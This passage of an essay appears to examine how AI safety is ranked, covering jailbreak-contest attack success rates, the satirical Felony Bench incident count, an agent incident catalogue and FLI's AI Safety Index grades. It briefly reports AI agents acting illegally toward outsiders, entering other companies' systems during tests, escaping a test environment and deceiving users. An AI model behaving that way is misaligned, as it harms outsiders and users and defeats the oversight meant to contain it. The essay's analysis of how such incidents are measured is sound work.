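ART will become less informative if developers train their models to resist its attacks. One purpose of the contest was to help its sponsors improve their next models, so they received all the attacks. But a better score on those attacks might not mean better protection against new ones. Gray Swan now runs a public record of safety tests, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private and takes attacks from 19 public competitions. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt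 had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon.

The published ranking for the 2025 contest left seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request, and none of the seven was in the top eight. Anonymity may have persuaded companies to enter models they would otherwise have held back, as TREC's ban on advertising was meant to do. But it also removes the public pressure on companies to improve poor results and prevents buyers from learning which models to avoid.

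### Counting incidents by company

Felony Bench is a satirical leaderboard that counts how many times each company's agents have done something apparently illegal to outsiders. Its scale runs from "most illegal" to "least illegal". As of its last entry, dated 9 August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place.

| Company | Incidents | Entries that cite the company or AISI |
|---|---|---|
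| Anthropic | 8 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 8 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 0 | – |
| Moonshot | 0 | – |

Fifteen of the 17 incidents are on the list because a company or AISI published them. The scores therefore depend on how hard people looked and how much they disclosed, as well as on what the agents did. Suppose two companies' agents each cause 20 incidents. The first company searches its records and publishes 15, and the second barely looks and publishes one. A count would make the first company appear 15 times as dangerous, and it could have improved its score by searching less.

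Anthropic's entries on Felony Bench include three companies whose systems its models had entered during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. Under Felony Bench's rules, that discovery would have raised Anthropic's score from eight to nine, although it did not change how the models had behaved.

Rankings also depend on what they count. Felony Bench counts kinds of action instead of runs, so the nine-to-one ratio between Anthropic and OpenAI in AISI's July test becomes four to two. It also leaves out cases in which an agent only escaped its test environment, including one with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

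Even serious collections of AI incidents are a poor basis for ranking companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that began as research for a report on risks in early 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, and the other three were in a post by OpenAI. The catalogue scores each case for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people. This is useful for learning what can go wrong, but using the catalogue to compare companies would mostly measure which ones publish detailed reports.

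A fair comparison would need a rate, such as incidents per million sessions, and every company would have to search its records equally thoroughly. Without both, a score of zero could mean that a company's agents behaved well, that few people used them, or that nobody checked the records for incidents.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for binding AI safety standards, rewards disclosure in its rankings. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including information sharing. Seven outside experts assign the grades from public documents and material the companies supply. FLI hopes that making companies' practices comparable will create "reputational pressure" to improve them.

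In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and Meta got a D+. Three companies failed. MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the numerical scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic scored 2.66, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

Unlike a simple ranking, letter grades can show that the top company's result was mediocre. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) nevertheless opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts. Those experts had compared nine companies and given none of them more than a C− for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. They had also criticised Anthropic's military work.

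These grades are judgements about companies, and they can't show how a particular model will behave. A company with excellent policies could release a model with a serious fault that its tests missed. The experts also had to decide how good a policy must be to earn a B, and another panel might have been more generous. FLI has no product to sell, but it has a political aim. Its chair, Max Tegmark, argues that voluntary commitments were never going to be enough, and low grades support that argument. Sceptical readers can more easily check whether the grades are fair because FLI used outside experts and 37 published indicators.

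The same edition also provides early, discouraging evidence on whether reputational pressure works. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the experts found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments to pause development. According to Krishan, Anthropic now considers a pause only if its competitors pause too, OpenAI has attached similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped their commitments.

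Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta may have improved in other areas, or its rivals may have done worse. Either way, a company can climb a safety ranking while abandoning a promise that the ranking's judges consider essential. The four companies that retreated hold the top four places, so fear of a bad rank did not stop them. They might have retreated further without the index. To find out, researchers would have to compare how companies changed after FLI began grading them with how similar companies that it has never graded changed over the same period.
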